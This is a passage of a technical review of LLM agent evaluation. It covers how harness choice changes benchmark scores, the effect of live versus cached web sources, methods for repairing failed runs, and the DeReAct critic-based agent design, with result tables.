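Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, moved seven benchmarks to a single ReAct harness, keeping each benchmark's tasks and its rules for success. They compared their results with the scores reported for the original harnesses, and some of the differences were very large. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, two older models changed places:

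| Model | Original harness | UniACE harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |

The new harness suited GPT-3.5 Turbo but not GPT-4o. In the traces, GPT-3.5 Turbo more often wrote short tool calls that the harness could run directly, while GPT-4o's longer output delayed its calls or broke the format. Other conditions may also have differed between the two sets of results.

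The clearest example of a format problem is a database test, where GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 36.7 to 63.3 per cent with a different harness. The original harness required the model to write its actions as plain text and often could not parse them. A final-answer metric would have recorded these parsing failures as failures to answer database questions.

The researchers ran one question in two harnesses, keeping the model, the tools and the live web the same. It asked who runs the school attended by the coach of the most successful Olympic women's football team. Gemini 2.5 Flash began with the same three searches in both harnesses. In the original harness, it then answered "I do not know", although its last search had found the coach. In the UniACE harness, it continued and found the right name.

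The original instructions told the model to write exactly those words if it did not know the answer. The UniACE instructions included an example with several searches in a row and told the model to try a different approach after repeated errors. The harnesses also stored the trace differently. Because these all differed at once, the comparison shows that the harness can determine the outcome, but not which part of the harness was responsible.

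The fault may also lie in the sources the agent reads. On the set of search tasks that includes the football question, Qwen3-30B answered 24.5 per cent correctly with live web pages and 59.0 per cent with saved copies that people had checked. Some live pages had disappeared or blocked the agent, and others were full of advertising. The saved collection was also easier to search, so problems with the live pages do not explain the whole gap.

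An engineer can use the same approach on a smaller scale by rerunning the failed tasks twice, once with another model in the same harness and once with the same model in another harness. If only one of these changes removes the failure, the component that was replaced is the likely cause. When the failure depends on the combination of model and harness, as on the retail tasks, attributing it to either one alone makes little sense.

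### Does repairing the located step help?

If diagnosis works, repairing the located step should turn failures into successes. *DoVer* (2025) tests this by forming a hypothesis about the cause of a failed run, editing the plan or a message at the suspected step and letting the agents continue. It recovered 18 per cent of the failures in one of its two main sets of tasks and 28 per cent in the other. A failed repair is hard to interpret, because either the diagnosis or the edit may have been wrong.

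*CausalFlow* (2026) changes individual steps and reruns what follows to find the smallest repair that works. It reports turning a substantial fraction of failed runs into successes in mathematics, programming, web research and medical browsing. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, when it cannot run the later steps it only predicts them, which is weaker evidence than a real rerun. They also describe AgentDebug, which restarts an agent from its critical step with feedback about the error. None of the three reports how closely its restored runs match the originals.

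These results show that some failed runs can be repaired from an intermediate step, but the recovery rate can overstate how much the diagnosis helps unless it is compared with the rate for retrying without a diagnosis.

Shen and colleagues compared good and bad diagnoses more directly, with a simpler repair: abandon the run and start the task again with the steps that remain. They calculated the effect on tasks that the agent sometimes solves:

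| When the agent starts again | Expected success rate |
|---|---|
| Never | 44% |
| When their measurements show that a fresh start is better | 57% |
| At the step a judge labels as the first mistake | 36–41% |

Restarting at the step a judge labelled did harm partly because the judges also found mistakes in runs that were going to succeed. The comparison favours the measurements, since the researchers assumed that these would never interrupt a successful run. In a check, 39 per cent of 240 real restarts succeeded, compared with an estimated 26 per cent if the agent had continued. The measurements show how much an accurate diagnosis helps, but they took hundreds of reruns per failure, which is too many for ordinary use.

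Rahman and colleagues found a less demanding use for diagnosis. They trained a small model, Scout, to locate the first mistake in a run, then used it to choose the best of several runs on the same task. This raised success from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, but only from 75.6 to 78.0 per cent on SWE-bench. Scout does not repair the runs, so the method helps only when at least one of them has already succeeded.

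### DeReAct, a redesign of the loop

An engineer who finds the same fault in many runs can change the agent's design instead of repairing each run. In a ReAct agent, one model chooses the actions and also decides when the task is finished, so nothing stops a bad action or a premature answer. Vohra, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeReAct*, divide these decisions among three parts:

- The Brain does the task and proposes each action, as in ReAct.
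- The Critic checks the action before it runs and can reject it, for example if it has a syntax error or breaks an explicit requirement. It doesn't judge strategy.
- The Context Manager rewrites a short summary after each action, using only facts that the environment supports. It rejects a final answer if the summary doesn't show that the task is complete.

The researchers tested the design with three models as the Brain, on 165 questions from GAIA and 489 problems from SWE-bench Verified. All three models are now well behind the best. The success rates are averages over three attempts, and the costs are for one GAIA run:

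| Agent | GAIA | SWE-bench Verified | Mean cost | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, ReAct | 34.9% | 37.0% | $0.02 | $0.01 |
| Qwen3-Coder, DeReAct | 41.4% | 44.0% | $3.67 | $0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ReAct | 50.3% | 48.9% | $0.57 | $0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeReAct | 54.5% | 54.1% | $5.08 | $0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, ReAct | 61.6% | 65.9% | $1.70 | $0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, DeReAct | 62.6% | 65.6% | $4.85 | $0.64 |

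DeReAct clearly helped Qwen3-Coder on both benchmarks and Sonnet on SWE-bench. Sonnet's gain on GAIA could be due to chance, and Opus showed no real change on either benchmark. The Critic rejected only 1 to 2 per cent of Opus's actions, so it had little to correct.

When the researchers removed one part at a time, they found that the cause of Qwen3-Coder's gain depended on the task. On GAIA, the Context Manager alone added 4.9 points and the Critic alone added 0.7. On SWE-bench, the Critic alone added 6.6 points, while the Context Manager alone lowered the score by 3.5. The Context Manager rejected 93 per cent of the agent's final answers there, so a team that only counted rejections would have thought it was helping. In a sample of those runs, only 37 per cent of its summaries preserved the evidence well.

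A weak checker can also lower a strong agent's score. With Opus as the Brain and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the Context Manager, the GAIA score fell by 3 to 5 points, depending on how much of the trace the Brain received. The Opus results in the table come from the best of several such settings.

Opus gave better-supported answers with DeReAct than with ReAct. A separate judge found complete evidence in 69.7 per cent of its GAIA runs with DeReAct, compared with 61.3 per cent with ReAct, and the share of runs in which the agent admitted guessing fell from 21.0 to 15.1 per cent. Final-answer accuracy barely changed, partly because some of the guesses with ReAct were right.

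On GAIA, replacing the weakest agent's model worked better than redesigning its loop. A plain ReAct agent on Sonnet scored about nine points higher than DeReAct on Qwen3-Coder, at less than a sixth of the mean cost. The researchers allowed up to 1,000 steps per run, and a few very long runs raised the mean costs. A lower limit would reduce the cost gap, but Sonnet with ReAct was also cheaper in a typical run, at $0.13 against $0.35.
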